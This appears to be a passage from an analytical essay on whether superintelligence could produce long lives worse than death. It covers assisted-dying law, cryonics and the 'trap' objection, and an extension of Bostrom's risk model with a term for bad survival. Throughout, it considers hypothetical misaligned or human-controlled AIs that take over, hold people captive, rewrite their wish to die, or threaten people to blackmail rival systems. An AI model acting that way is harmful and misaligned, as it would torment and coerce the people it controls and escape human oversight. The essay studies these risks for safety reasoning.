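To die, Elina only had to stop taking the elixir. Similarly, in many countries a competent adult can refuse or stop medical treatment, even if it would save their life. Schneider relies on this right when he argues that society should offer Alice the treatment and leave the decision to her.

Refusing rejuvenation treatment might be a slow way to die. A person with the body of a 25-year-old who stopped treatment would start to age again, and could expect to live for another half-century or more. That might suit someone who had simply had enough of life, but it would do very little for someone in agony.

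Existing laws on assisted dying would not fit a person who suffers but does not age well. Oregon requires a terminal illness with a prognosis of six months or less, which a healthy, ageless person would never have. Dutch law doesn't require terminal illness, but the suffering must be unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and there must be no reasonable alternative. If a superintelligence could cure almost anything, doctors could hardly ever say improvement was impossible. A person could then be refused an assisted death because relief existed in principle, even though the AI refused to provide it. A sensible law would count only relief the person could actually get.

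Oregon's annual reports also suggest why the option to die matters to people. Patients who ask for help to die mention loss of autonomy far more often than pain, which is consistent with the dread of dependence in Rubin's survey. Having that option can make life more bearable even for people who never use it, because staying alive is then a choice. Custody without the option would take that choice away from everyone, including people who would never have chosen to die.

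### Relief at almost no cost

Long lives worse than death are unlikely, on one argument, because an AI that could stop ageing could surely relieve suffering easily too. Bostrom imagines superintelligence regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's patients have lost, and a damaged pain nerve should be no harder to repair.

This is a strong argument about illness. Rejuvenation would, as a by-product, eliminate most of the conditions that Rubin's patients dreaded, whether or not the AI cared how anyone felt. *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes the philosopher Christine Overall's view that a longer life is better, other things being equal, as long as one is in minimally good health. An ageless person would nearly always meet that condition. But the healthy prisoner meets it too, and her health does not relieve the misery of captivity,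 humiliation and deliberate cruelty.

For those kinds of misery, relief depends on what the AI wants. In 2017 the Lancet Commission on Palliative Care and Pain Relief estimated that the world could close its shortage of morphine for people in severe pain for about $145 million a year at the lowest available prices. Hardly anyone wants those patients to suffer, yet the poorer half of the world's population receives about 1% of the supply. The obstacles are mostly weak health systems and excessive fear of addiction, which would not stop a superintelligence, but the shortage shows that very cheap relief can fail to arrive because it isn't important enough to the people who could provide it. A superintelligence that cared even slightly about how people felt would probably provide relief, but the low cost wouldn't matter to one that didn't care at all.

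An AI whose objective contains only a survival term is a more complicated case, because misery can kill. Bostrom lists "suicidal depression" alongside infections and accidents as a cause of death that superintelligence could reduce. But to an AI that counts only deaths, depression is a problem only because some patients die of it. The AI could prevent those deaths by curing the depression, by making suicide impossible, or by removing the wish to die from the patient's brain and leaving everything else the same. All three might be easy, and all three would bring the number of these deaths to zero, so the ease of curing depression gives this AI no reason to choose the cure over the alternatives.

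### Removing the wish to die

Changing how people feel about pain can bring real relief. Some patients who had lobotomies for severe pain in the mid-twentieth century reported that they still felt the pain but no longer minded it. If the pain is no longer unpleasant, the person is better off in at least that respect, even if the damage to their other abilities is dreadful.

If an AI removed only the wish to die, the person would still hate every day but would never conclude that they wanted no more of them. Tsevat's weak correlation suggests that this is less strange than it sounds, since many patients who rated their quality of life poorly would give up hardly any of their remaining time for better health. An AI could make that correlation much weaker. Its captives might then refuse to give up even a day of miserable life for a year of health, and a health economist who interviewed them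 would record a quality weight of 1, the value for full health.

Schneider says it would be absurd to tell patients who think their lives worth living that they are mistaken. That is convincing when people have come to terms with an illness, but not when someone else has installed the judgement. The definition of a state worse than death therefore includes what a person would judge, as well as what they do judge. The test is then what they would say if the AI had not interfered, as it is for consent that an AI has manipulated.

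The answer might be clear in the first year, when friends could remember what the person used to want. After several centuries it could be very hard to find, because everyone changes over such a period and there might be nobody left to say which changes the AI had made. An observer could still look for signs of suffering that don't depend on the person's opinion of their life, such as whether they sleep, what they try to avoid, and whether anything gives them pleasure. An AI that controlled their brain could alter those signs too, but restoring sleep and pleasure and removing everything the person wanted to avoid would go a long way towards making the life better.

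## Cryonics as a test of the argument

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people's bodies or brains after legal death, usually at very low temperatures, in the hope that someone will one day revive them. No human being has yet been revived from such temperatures except as an embryo, as the cryonics organisation Alcor acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. People who sign up accept the chance of an indefinitely long life without knowing who would control it, a choice that is still hypothetical for everyone else. Anyone able to repair a frozen brain could presumably also stop ageing, and a revived person would at first depend on them completely.

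### Nothing to lose

The standard argument for signing up is that it can only help. Robert Ettinger, the physics instructor who first seriously proposed cryonics, wrote in 1964 that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave", a line that Daniel Story (2024) quotes in *Cryonics: Traps and Transformations*. With bad luck, Ettinger reasoned, frozen people would simply stay dead, as they would have in the grave. Ralph Merkle's *Will Cryonics Work?* presents the same reasoning as a table:

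| | Cryonics works | Cryonics doesn't work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preserved | Alive | Dead |
| Not preserved | Dead | Dead |

In game theory, an option is weakly dominant if it is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. Preservation is weakly dominant here, so its supporters don't need to know how likely revival is. However, the table leaves out money. Alcor charges at least $80,000 to preserve a head and $200,000 for a whole body, which most members cover with life insurance. Supporters consider these sums small compared with centuries of life. Richard Gibson's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation* likens the choice to Pascal's argument for believing in God, in which a huge possible reward justifies a modest stake.

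Merkle puts the chance of success at 85% or higher, given a good preservation and the expected progress in nanotechnology, but he reaches that figure by "discounting dystopian futures". He mostly has in mind the collapse of civilisation, after which the patients would thaw and stay dead. His table includes no outcome in which a patient is revived and regrets it. Tena Thau (2020), in *Cryonics for All?*, is more careful, and says that a longer life is a benefit provided the added years are worth living. A supporter who accepts that condition also has to say something about what those years would be like.

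### The trap objection

Story defines a trap as a situation in which a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living and the person can't end it. His present-day examples include some cases of late-stage Alzheimer's disease and intractable depression. In the three-rate model, the rates of exit and recovery are both zero in a trap. If preservation could lead to a trap, the table needs another column for that outcome.

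| | No revival | Revival into a good life | Revival into a trap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preserved | Dead | Much better than death | Much worse than death |
| Not preserved | Dead | Dead | Dead |

Preservation is now better in one column and worse in another, so it isn't dominant. Story can make this point without saying how likely the trap is, as long as the possibility is serious enough to matter to someone making the decision.

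He gives two such possibilities. One is that future humans or a superintelligent AI might revive someone and do agonising research on them without qualms. The other is that a technology company might upload the person to a virtual world that runs minds at 10,000 times normal speed, and forbid its profitable residents to leave. If the company ran that world for 50 years, the person would experience 500,000 years of unbearable tedium. Story's earlier essay, *Cryonics: The Trap Objection* (2022), includes two cases that don't depend on cruelty or greed. In one, the process damages a patient's brain and she lives for centuries with severe dementia. In the other, she can't adjust to an unfamiliar society that prohibits suicide and can enforce the ban.

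Story sets aside possibilities he considers idle, such as that we live in a simulation whose makers will punish cryonics users with billions of years of agony. Strictly speaking, even that possibility would stop cryonics from being the dominant choice. But if far-fetched possibilities counted, hardly any choice would be dominant, and the objection would not be specific to cryonics. He takes cruel research seriously because intelligent beings sometimes harm others when it suits them, and because a person from the past could be a rare source of knowledge. Those reasons make the risk hard to dismiss, but they don't show that it is large, and Story doesn't claim that it is.

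Supporters of cryonics have usually answered worries about an unpleasant future by saying that revived people wouldn't have to stay in it. Ettinger wrote that people who disliked what they found could destroy themselves or "climb back into the freezer". That answer fails if the reviver doesn't let them. Story adds that deeply miserable people may be unwilling to end their lives even when they are free to, so revival could leave someone worse off even if the reviver doesn't stop them.

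Story has a separate objection, based on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences. These are experiences that teach people what something is like and change what they want. Before having a child, for example, people can't know in enough detail what being a parent will be like for them, and their present goals are a poor guide to what they will care about afterwards. Life in the distant future would probably be transformative too. Someone living in 400 BCE couldn't have judged whether life in the United States today would be good for them, even if it would have been. Story therefore argues that we can't simply enter revival in the table as a benefit.

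This objection undermines confident pessimism as much as confident optimism. It is also weaker when applied to extreme outcomes, because we know enough about agony to say that centuries of it would be bad, even if we have no idea whether we would enjoy the pastimes of the year 2600.

Story concludes only that the standard argument fails. Cryonics might still be a good gamble, but its supporters would have to show that traps are unlikely compared with good revivals, and he suspects that nobody can show this yet. He takes no position on whether signing up is ever prudent, and allows that curiosity or a taste for adventure could be a reason. In 2022 he had called declining preservation "arguably the safer and better option". Declining is certainly safer, because nobody can trap a person who stays dead, but whether it is better depends on the odds and on how good the good lives would be, which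 are as uncertain as the traps.

### Would a bad world revive anyone?

The best reply to Story is that only a good world would bother to revive cryonics patients. The online post *Cryonics companies should let people make conditions for reawakening* reports that both Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, another provider, gave this answer. Ben Best, in *Cryonics − Frequently Asked Questions*, also says that in a dystopia cryonicists "probably won't be reanimated at all". One practical reason is that the liquid nitrogen around the patients slowly boils away, so they would thaw if society collapsed or lost interest.

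Alcor also doesn't expect to depend on strangers. Its contracts commit it to attempting revival when it judges in good faith that this is in the member's best interests, and most trustees of its patient trusts must have a close relative or partner in storage. Best expects the most recently preserved people to wake first, while they still have living friends to greet them, and then to revive people they knew. Story answers that a different organisation may be looking after the body by the time revival becomes possible.

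The reply depends on selection. Even if most possible futures were bad, most of the futures in which anyone revived the patients could still be good. This is convincing for futures of collapse or indifference, which probably make up a large share of the bad ones. But Best also claims that the future will either be more advanced "in every way" or be unable to revive anyone. A misaligned superintelligence would fit neither description, because it could have all the necessary technology without the morals. If it took power suddenly, it might also find the patients well preserved, because people who cared about them had kept the nitrogen topped up until then.

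Most motives that could lead an AI to hold living people give it little reason to revive frozen ones. An AI whose goal is that nobody now alive ever dies can ignore people who are legally dead. One that minimises deaths should leave them in storage, because a revived person could die again. It might even count frozen people as alive and freeze everyone else, since very little can kill a person at −196°C. An AI that maximised years of human life would revive frozen people only if repairing a damaged brain took fewer resources than making a new person.

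Exploitation gives an AI little reason to revive frozen people either, since it could use living people, or copies of them, as workers or experimental subjects. Story's point about rare specimens would apply only if the reviver came much later. If an AI took over within the next few decades, billions of people from the same era would still be alive, and the frozen ones would add little.

Some motives for harm do require a particular person. In a discussion titled *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, one participant feared that an AI or a civilisation would build a real hell to punish people for their sins. Moral views change, and future people might feel about meat eaters as we feel about slaveholders. An AI could also revive someone as a hostage to bargain with a person who loved them. These cases seem possible but rare.

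The selection reply is weakest against a reviver who means well. Another participant in that discussion worried less about an outright unfriendly AI than about a partially aligned one, which might revive people for the same reason a good society would. Well-meaning humans can also create traps. Story suggests that a virtual world might prohibit suicide for generally sound paternalistic reasons, and that the rule could still be terrible for a revived person very unlike the other residents.

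### The same suffering for someone else

Many people interested in preservation also worry about s-risks. Andy McKenzie (2022) argues in *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death* that preservation doesn't add to them, because a malevolent AI that wanted to torture human minds could simulate as many as it liked, whether or not anyone had chosen preservation. This is a good argument about the total amount of suffering, at least if the AI isn't looking for particular people. It is much less reassuring to someone who is deciding whether to sign up and wants to know if they would be among the victims. McKenzie rejects the idea that people are replaceable, so he has reason to care about that question too, but he says his post is about how to spend charitable money, not whether individuals should sign up.

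McKenzie's estimate of the benefits includes only good outcomes. He assumes that preservation costs $10,000, has a 1% chance of working, and gives a revived person 10,000 quality-adjusted years. That comes to $100 per quality-adjusted year, which he says is about as cost-effective as bed nets against malaria. Suppose, for illustration, that one revival in ten led to a trap of the same length. If the trapped years were moderately bad, with a quality weight of −1, the cost would rise only to $125, which would barely weaken his case. If they were bad enough to have a weight of −9, as torture might be, the expected benefit would be zero.

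A stranger argument from online debate about s-risks and cryonics is that refusing preservation increases the share of a person's possible revivals that are hostile. If she refuses and asks never to be resurrected, she could return only if an AI ignored her wishes, perhaps by reconstructing her from records. Suppose that with preservation she is revived in 100 of 1,000 possible futures, and 10 of those revivals are hostile. Without it, an AI reconstructs her in two, both hostile. Refusing raises the hostile share from 10% to 100% but reduces the number of hostile futures from ten to two.

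The number seems to be what matters, because she suffers in none of the futures where she stays dead. A reply in the same debate shows how looking only at proportions can mislead. In its example, someone who faces ten minutes of suffering at −5,000 units a minute could add ten trillion years at −4,999 units a minute. This would improve the average, but nobody should accept it.

### If the AI that revives people is misaligned

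In 2025, *Annabelle's Shortform* asked how cryonics could still make sense for people who expected AI to go badly. Most catastrophes would destroy the frozen patients along with everyone else. It suggested that in the remaining futures, the reviver was increasingly likely to be a misaligned superintelligence that wanted humans for its own purposes, such as trade.

One reply compared signing up for cryonics to planning an ordinary career. Such plans are useful if the world continues more or less as normal, and dropping them doesn't help if the world ends. This answers the concern that the patients might be destroyed, since they would lose only the money they had paid, but it doesn't address the risk that something hostile might revive them.

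An Alcor member agreed that a higher risk of catastrophe made cryonics less worthwhile, but doubted that misaligned AIs would prefer frozen people to living ones. Preservation damages the brain, so an AI would have to reconstruct what was lost, and even if that was easy, scanning an intact brain would probably be easier. The member accepted that preservation exposes people to whatever an AI might do with their brains, just as being alive at the time would. Preservation therefore adds to the risk mainly for people who would otherwise have died before an AI takeover.

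How much Annabelle's worry matters depends on how often misaligned AIs would revive frozen people. In the following illustration, which uses invented figures, an aligned AI revives a given patient half the time and gives them a good life, while every revival by a misaligned AI is hostile.

| Chance that the AI is aligned | Good revivals per hostile one, if a misaligned AI revives 1 patient in 1,000 | Good revivals per hostile one, if it revives 1 in 10 |
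| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 4,500 | 45 |
| 50% | 500 | 5 |
| 10% | 56 | 0.6 |

Growing pessimism about alignment makes the odds of a good revival over a hostile one 81 times worse in both columns. In the middle column, a good revival remains much more likely even when alignment probably fails, but in the last column a hostile revival becomes more likely. The Alcor member's point about intact brains is a reason to think the middle column is closer to the truth, though no one has data on how misaligned superintelligences treat frozen people.

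Preservation might also affect the risk from AI. According to the Cryonics Society, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that if dying people had a plausible way to reach future medicine, people would feel less pressure to rush AI development for immediate cures. He cites surveys in which the median neuroscientist gave a 40% chance that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain, and the median doctor gave a 25% chance of eventual revival. The Society calls his essay speculative. If he is right, widespread preservation could make a misaligned reviver less likely, but one person signing up would hardly change the pressure.

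### Conditions on revival

Some people would sign up if they could set terms. The post that reported the organisations' selection reply proposed a binding agreement to revive a person only if the reviver could guarantee their right to die. Its author feared a benevolent future society more than a selfish one, because a benevolent one might be as sure that it knew best as present society is. The author's own childhood had been miserable in ways that society considered proper, and the law returns runaway children to their homes.

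Readers disagreed about what Alcor already allows. One remembered a ten-page form that let members specify, for example, whether they would accept uploading and how many other people had to be revived before them. The author had asked for conditions and been refused. Another reader quoted an Alcor representative as saying that most members submit a statement of revival preferences, but Alcor "cannot guarantee that it will be followed".

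A stronger proposal in the discussion of worse-than-death outcomes was an "out-clause", under which the organisation would end a patient's preservation if specified warning signs appeared. These might include a dictator's army about to take over the world or an unfriendly AI about to be built. The organisation would act while it still controlled the body, so the clause wouldn't depend on the goodwill of whoever later revived the patient.

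Instructions to end a patient's preservation if the future looked dangerous would work only with enough warning, and a fast AI takeover might give none. A new law might forbid the organisation to act, or staff might misread the instructions. After thousands of years, perhaps nobody would be able to read them. One participant preferred postponing revival to ending preservation, since bad times may pass while the patient remains in storage. That would preserve the chance of a good revival, but it would also leave the body available to whoever took over next.

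Conditions that apply at revival are most useful when the reviver is willing to follow them but wouldn't otherwise know what the patient wanted. A member could refuse uploading, which would rule out Story's virtual world, or insist on waiting until revivals no longer caused brain damage. Conditions offer the least protection against the revivers people fear most. A hostile AI would ignore them. A paternalistic society might ignore them too, particularly any about a right to die, and offer psychiatric treatment instead.

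The proposal's author eventually decided to sign up without any guarantee. In a July 2023 note, the author put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 90% and had almost no hope left that humans would align AI. But the author thought a superintelligence might become friendly by itself, much as human morality had changed since people imagined the saints enjoying the torments of the damned. Insurance turned out to be the obstacle, because the author received disability payments and an adviser said that insurers wouldn't cover anyone who did.

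None of these arguments gives any reason to shorten a present life, which is a different decision from declining a future revival. Someone who declines preservation gives up only a speculative chance of living again after death. Ending their present life would take away years and relationships, along with any chance that present troubles will pass, to avoid a danger whose probability nobody knows. Anyone whose fears about the future turn into thoughts of suicide should talk to someone they trust, a doctor or a crisis line straight away.

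## Weighing bad long lives against good ones

Someone who signs up for cryonics gambles only with their own life, while building superintelligence would be a similar gamble for everyone alive at the time. Bostrom has calculated that this gamble could be worthwhile for those people even at a very high risk of death. But he assumes that death is the worst thing that can happen to them. Adding lives worse than death to his model can lower the tolerable risk from 97% to below 10% or hardly change it, depending on how likely, how bad and how long those lives would be.

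### A risky operation

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. The patient may die in surgery, but without it the disease will kill him. Bostrom prefers this to the common analogy with Russian roulette because people will still die of age and illness if no one builds superintelligence.

In the simplest version of his model, people launch superintelligence immediately or never. Launching kills everyone at once with probability x, and otherwise raises their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

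He then gives each year a quality weight, q0 before the launch and q1 after it. With m0 and m1 as the yearly mortality hazards before and after, launching is worthwhile if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%. Length matters much more, since the limit would be 33% if superintelligence added just 20 years to people's lives and didn't improve them.

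Both quality weights must be positive, and death counts as zero. The risk x is the chance that AI causes human extinction or, more generally, the expected share of people it kills. A misaligned superintelligence might leave people alive, so Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97%, "plausibly as high as 100%".

That suggestion depends on how well and how long the survivors live. Suppose misalignment is certain, and the AI kills half of humanity and lets the other half live out the 40 years they had left. The average person then gets 20 years, half of what they would have had without the launch. To make up the difference, the survivors would need 80 good years each, so the AI would have to extend their lives. The case for tolerating a 100% chance of misalignment therefore relies on life extension by a misaligned AI. Life extension could also make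 bad survival much worse, because the AI could keep people in permanent agony and prevent them from dying.

### One more term

The following extension of the model is an illustration and comes from no published source. Let p be the chance that a superintelligence turns out misaligned. In a share s of misaligned outcomes, people survive in lives worse than death, and in the rest everyone dies. Let k be the number of good years it takes to make up for one bad year, and let L0, L1 and Lb be the average lengths of ordinary, good and bad lives. Launching is better than never launching if

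(1 − p) × L1 − p × s × k × Lb > L0

which is the same as

p < (1 − L0/L1) / (1 + s × k × Lb/L1)

When s is zero, this gives Bostrom's 97%. The table shows the limit when s is 0.1, meaning one misaligned outcome in ten leads to bad lives.

| Good years needed to offset one bad year (k) | Highest tolerable p if bad lives last 40 years | Highest tolerable p if bad lives last 1,400 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
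| 1 | 97% | 88% |
| 10 | 94% | 49% |
| 100 | 76% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 1.0% |

At the 8.8% limit, the average person can expect about 1,276 good years and 12 bad ones. If each bad year cancels 100 good ones, 40 good years are left, the same as without a launch.

Life extension lowers the limit more as k grows. At k = 1, extending the bad lives from 40 years to 1,400 lowers the limit by about a tenth. At k = 100, it divides the limit by more than eight, and at higher values the divisor approaches 35, the ratio between the two lifespans. People who give suffering the most weight therefore have the most reason to care whether a bad outcome includes a cure for ageing.

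Because s and k are multiplied, a tenfold disagreement about how likely bad survival is has the same effect as a tenfold disagreement about how bad it is. Two people could both arrive at a limit of 8.8%, one by expecting bad survival in 10% of misaligned outcomes and setting k at 100, the other by expecting it in 1% and setting k at 1,000. They would agree about the launch, but new evidence about AI behaviour might change one person's limit and not the other's.

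The formula also covers custody that is mildly good, for which k is negative. Suppose one misaligned outcome in ten gives everyone 1,400 years, each worth 0.3 of an ordinary year, and everyone dies in the other nine. Misalignment is then worth 42 ordinary years on average, slightly more than the 40 people would have without a launch, so the limit rises above 100% and even certain misalignment would be worth accepting. On these assumptions, Bostrom's optimistic remark is correct, because a small chance of long, dull contentment matters for the same reason that a small chance of long misery does.

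All these figures are averages over people, so a 10% chance that an AI traps everyone counts the same as a certainty that it traps one person in ten. A reader of Bostrom's paper noticed that Bostrom's definition of risk similarly equates a 97% chance that everyone dies with a deal that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that deal, but the reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the gamble worse, because the deal leaves some people alive.

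### What different evaluators put in for k

An evaluator with a symmetric view counts only how bad a year is for the person living it. If a good year has a quality weight of 1 and a tedious year has a weight of −0.1, k is 0.1 for tedium. Someone who would sacrifice fifty healthy years to avoid ten years of torture sets k at 5. With s at 0.1 and bad lives of 1,400 years, the limit is 96% for tedium and 65% for torture. A symmetric view can therefore support taking very large risks, even if the bad outcome is horrifying.

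A suffering-focused evaluator starts from the same judgement and multiplies it by an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. If ten units of happiness are needed to offset one unit of suffering, k for torture rises from 5 to 50 and the limit falls to 16%. The two evaluators may still agree completely about what the torture is like and how likely it is.

Some suffering-focused views hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. On these views, the formula gives a limit of zero whenever there is any chance of bad survival. But torture also exists without superintelligence, so someone who holds such a view would have to ask which choice leads to less of it. Suppose one person in 1,000 would otherwise spend their remaining 40 years in such agony, and that an aligned superintelligence would end it. With s at 0.1 and bad lives lasting 40 years, launching would reduce the expected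 years of agony if p were below 1%. If the bad lives lasted 1,400 years, p would have to be below 0.03%, so making them 35 times longer lowers the limit by the same factor.

A risk-averse evaluator can hold the symmetric view about suffering and still be much more cautious, because they give the worst possible outcome more weight than its probability alone would justify. Treating a 1% chance of long misery as a 5% chance has about the same effect as multiplying k by five.

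The value of k also depends on how good the good years are. If a superintelligence could make good years ten times as good as they are now, while bad years stayed 100 times as bad as today's good years are good, the limit would rise from 8.8% to about 50%. One participant in an online discussion of suffering risks argued that pain is stronger than pleasure only because evolution made it so. A crippling injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single pleasure affects them as much. People who could redesign their own minds might remove the imbalance. This is a fair reason not to assume that the worst must always be more extreme than the best. But a hostile AI could redesign its captives' minds too, so better technology doesn't necessarily make k smaller.

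None of these values of k includes the number of people affected. That number can't exceed about eight billion in a model that includes only people now alive. Counting minds that an AI might create would make the possible numbers of both good and bad lives far larger, and the balance would then depend on which kind of future produced more of these minds.

### When extra years count for less

Most people value a 1,400-year life less than 35 times as much as a 40-year one. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even if winning also paid $10,000. He represents this with a standard economic formula in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 1 − γ. Health economists' estimates suggest a γ of about 0.26. Someone with that γ would want at least a 60% chance of winning before taking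 the gamble, and would consider 1,400 years about 14 times as good as 40.

That lowers the limit without bad survival from 97% to 93%. Bostrom applies the formula only to good years because he doesn't consider bad ones. Its effect on bad lives depends on whether additional bad years also count for less, as the following calculations show. These calculations are not Bostrom's, but they keep s at 0.1 and k at 100.

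| How years count | Highest tolerable p if bad lives last 40 years | Highest tolerable p if bad lives last 1,400 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every year counts equally | 76% | 8.8% |
| Additional years count for less, whether good or bad | 54% | 8.4% |
| Only additional good years count for less | 54% | 3.5% |
| Every year counts equally, with 3% discounting | 6.7% | 4.0% |

The third row describes a common attitude. Many people think they would have had enough of a good life after a few centuries, but hardly anyone thinks the eighth century of agony would matter less than the first. A prioritarian might think it matters more. If good years count equally and a life's badness grows as the number of bad years to the power of 1.5, the limit for bad lives of 1,400 years is 1.6%.

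Bostrom also considers what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is bad but living much beyond it is not significantly better. On this view, rejuvenation would be valuable to a 30-year-old who would otherwise reach 70 only because it made life better. If it made each year twice as good, the highest tolerable risk would be 50% if no one survived into a bad life, and about 0.3% if bad lives lasted 1,400 years. He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses being old with the illness and loneliness that now accompany it, which a superintelligence could remove. He also cites the survey in which most hospital patients over 80 would trade very little of their remaining time for better health. These are good reasons to think a healthy 90-year-old still has a lot to live for, but they are much weaker evidence about lives that last for centuries.

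Bostrom also considers decision-makers who care less about what happens later, and takes 3% a year as a medium discount rate. At that rate, 1,400 years are worth about 33 and 40 years are worth about 18, so a successful launch is less than twice as good as no launch. Even with no bad survival, the limit falls to 44%. Discounting also reduces the weight of long bad lives, so in the last row it hardly matters whether they last 40 years or 1,400.

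That should not be much comfort. At a 3% annual discount rate, a year of suffering that begins a century from now counts for about 5% of one that begins today, and a year that begins in five centuries counts for less than a millionth. People may care that little about their own distant future, but discounting in 2026 would not reduce the suffering of someone still in custody after 500 years.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion than Bostrom without assuming that any lives are worse than death. In their model, a benevolent planner decides whether to develop AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. If the planner is realistically risk-averse, the benefit from higher consumption levels off. In one of their calibrations, even unlimited wealth can't raise a year's utility above 1. The planner will therefore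 pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and may prefer to give up the technology if the risk can't be eliminated.

The disagreement comes mainly from who can die in each model. The people in Bostrom's model will die anyway, so they have little to lose. Growiec and Prettner's planner acts for humanity, which has much more to lose because it could go on indefinitely without superintelligence. They mention physical or mental suffering "in a dystopian world under TAI rule", where TAI stands for transformative AI, but treat it as something that raises the risk of extinction or permanent incapacity. Utility in their model can never be negative, so their planner can't count a thousand years of misery as worse than extinction either.

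### Waiting for a safer launch

People can delay a launch rather than choose between now and never. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die at the ordinary rate. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk and the risk fell by 5% a year, waiting just under nine years would maximize life expectancy. The risk at launch would still be 32%, but each further year of waiting would lose more life to ordinary deaths than it saved through greater safety.

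Bad survival is easy to add to this calculation too, though Bostrom doesn't do so. Adding it has the same effect as multiplying the initial risk by 1 + s × k × Lb/L1, the denominator in the extended formula. With s at 0.1 and k at 100, the best wait is about 14 years if bad lives last 40 years, and about 56 years if they last 1,400. In the second case the risk at launch would be below 3%, but about three-quarters of the people now alive would have died before the launch and missed the chance of a long good life.

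This assumes that safety research reduces every bad outcome at the same rate. Research that made total failure less likely but near misses more likely could raise s while lowering p, and waiting would then be less useful than the model implies. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including that the apparatus needed to enforce it pushes the world towards totalitarianism. That could also lead to bad lives, but they would be of ordinary length unless someone had found another way to stop ageing. If never launching carried a 1% chance of 40 years at k = 100, the limit in the simple model would rise only from 8.8% to 9.1%.

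The case for taking risks would nearly disappear if ordinary medicine stopped ageing first. L0 would then equal L1, and people could gain from superintelligence only if it made their lives better. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing therapies could make a longer wait worthwhile, and he models a sudden fall in mortality before the launch. Some readers thought he should also have estimated how likely such a breakthrough was, since much of his argument depends on the deaths that waiting would cause.

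In his more detailed models, Bostrom often finds that people should develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because they can learn the most about safety once they have the actual system. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### The outcome he left out

In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader objected that it compares only three futures: normal lives followed by death, long lives for everyone, and death for everyone. It omits a fourth, in which AI makes things much worse than killing everyone, for instance by trapping large numbers of people in servitude they can't escape. The reader thought this was typical of near misses, and worried most about powerful people who align an AI with themselves and then rule everyone else forever.

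In an earlier discussion, the reader had heard the more hopeful prediction that, because human nature contains some altruism, a few of the powerful would set up "nature preserves" where powerless people could live happily. The reader had asked why most people would end up in the preserves and not under a less kind ruler, given that human nature contains other urges as well, but had received no answer.

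One participant replied that if rulers had no economic use for servants, their treatment of people would depend on whether they were sadistic or merely selfish. A selfish ruler would help the poor if it took hardly any of his wealth. The participant imagined a god-emperor who gave his subjects eternal life in luxury and had them brainwashed into gratitude, and thought this would not be ideal but might well be better than the present world, with its death and suffering. Others thought the real danger was the desire to dominate, which wealth doesn't satisfy. They imagined rulers who bred people selectively, traded them or made them act out wars. One doubted that kind rulers would restrain cruel ones, citing how few people have become vegan for the sake of animals.

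Indifferent rulers probably matter less here than either side assumed. A ruler who didn't want subjects would have little reason to stop someone else from taking them, so powerless people would tend to end up with rulers who wanted them, for good or bad reasons. Suppose kind rulers took nine people out of ten and gave them good lives, cruel rulers took the rest, and everyone lived equally long. The result would be worse than ordinary mortality if k were above about 8.7. An evaluator with a symmetric view would be satisfied with a large majority of kind rulers unless the cruelty was extreme, but one with a suffering-focused view might not be.

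The extended formula also leaves out the risk raised by the objection about rulers. An AI that obeys a cruel owner perfectly isn't misaligned in the technical sense, so reducing p to zero would not remove this risk. Let a be the chance that an aligned AI is used to give people 1,400 years of bad life. If p is zero, launching is worthwhile only if a is below (1 − L0/L1) / (1 + k). This threshold is 49% at k = 1 and just under 1% at k = 100. Someone who sets k at 100 would therefore need to be more than 99% sure that the people in charge would not use the AI this way.

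Another reader defended the omission because Bostrom limits the paper to what he calls mundane considerations and sets aside "arcane" ones, which the reader took to include suffering risks. Bostrom's list of arcane topics includes simulation theory, aliens, digital minds with moral status and trade between superintelligences, but not bad lives for existing people. Threats between rival superintelligences would probably fit under trade. A third reader pointed out that prison, slavery and torture are not arcane, since they happen every day. An AI that could rebuild a diseased body cell by cell could presumably also use that ability to hurt people. The reader who defended the omission agreed that the danger could be described in ordinary terms, by imagining one's political enemies winning forever.

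Bostrom can reasonably leave things out of a simple model, and he is open about using positive weights. The 97% is a correct answer to how much risk of death would be worth taking for a longer life. Anyone who uses it as the tolerable risk of misaligned AI also has to assume that s × k is close to zero, and Bostrom gives no argument for that.

### How likely is bad survival?

No published estimate of s is well grounded. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research come closest, but his guess that about half of humanity would survive a takeover doesn't cover how the survivors would live.

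General estimates of AI risk don't help much either. Growiec and Prettner collect published guesses of "p(doom)" ranging from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at 50%. They know of no expert estimates for the separate steps that lead to doom, such as takeover and misalignment. Their definition of doom also covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, so it includes quick deaths, comfortable captivity and centuries of misery.

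Asked in an online forum how likely suffering risks were compared with extinction, one participant replied that the field had no consensus. The participant said many people assumed suffering risks were very unlikely because they could imagine only one cause, an error that reversed the sign of the AI's goals. The participant now found other causes more plausible, especially a sadistic person controlling an obedient AI. In another discussion, someone thought that AIs would probably threaten living people to blackmail an aligned AI if there were between 10 and 100 rival systems. Neither discussion produced a usable figure for s.

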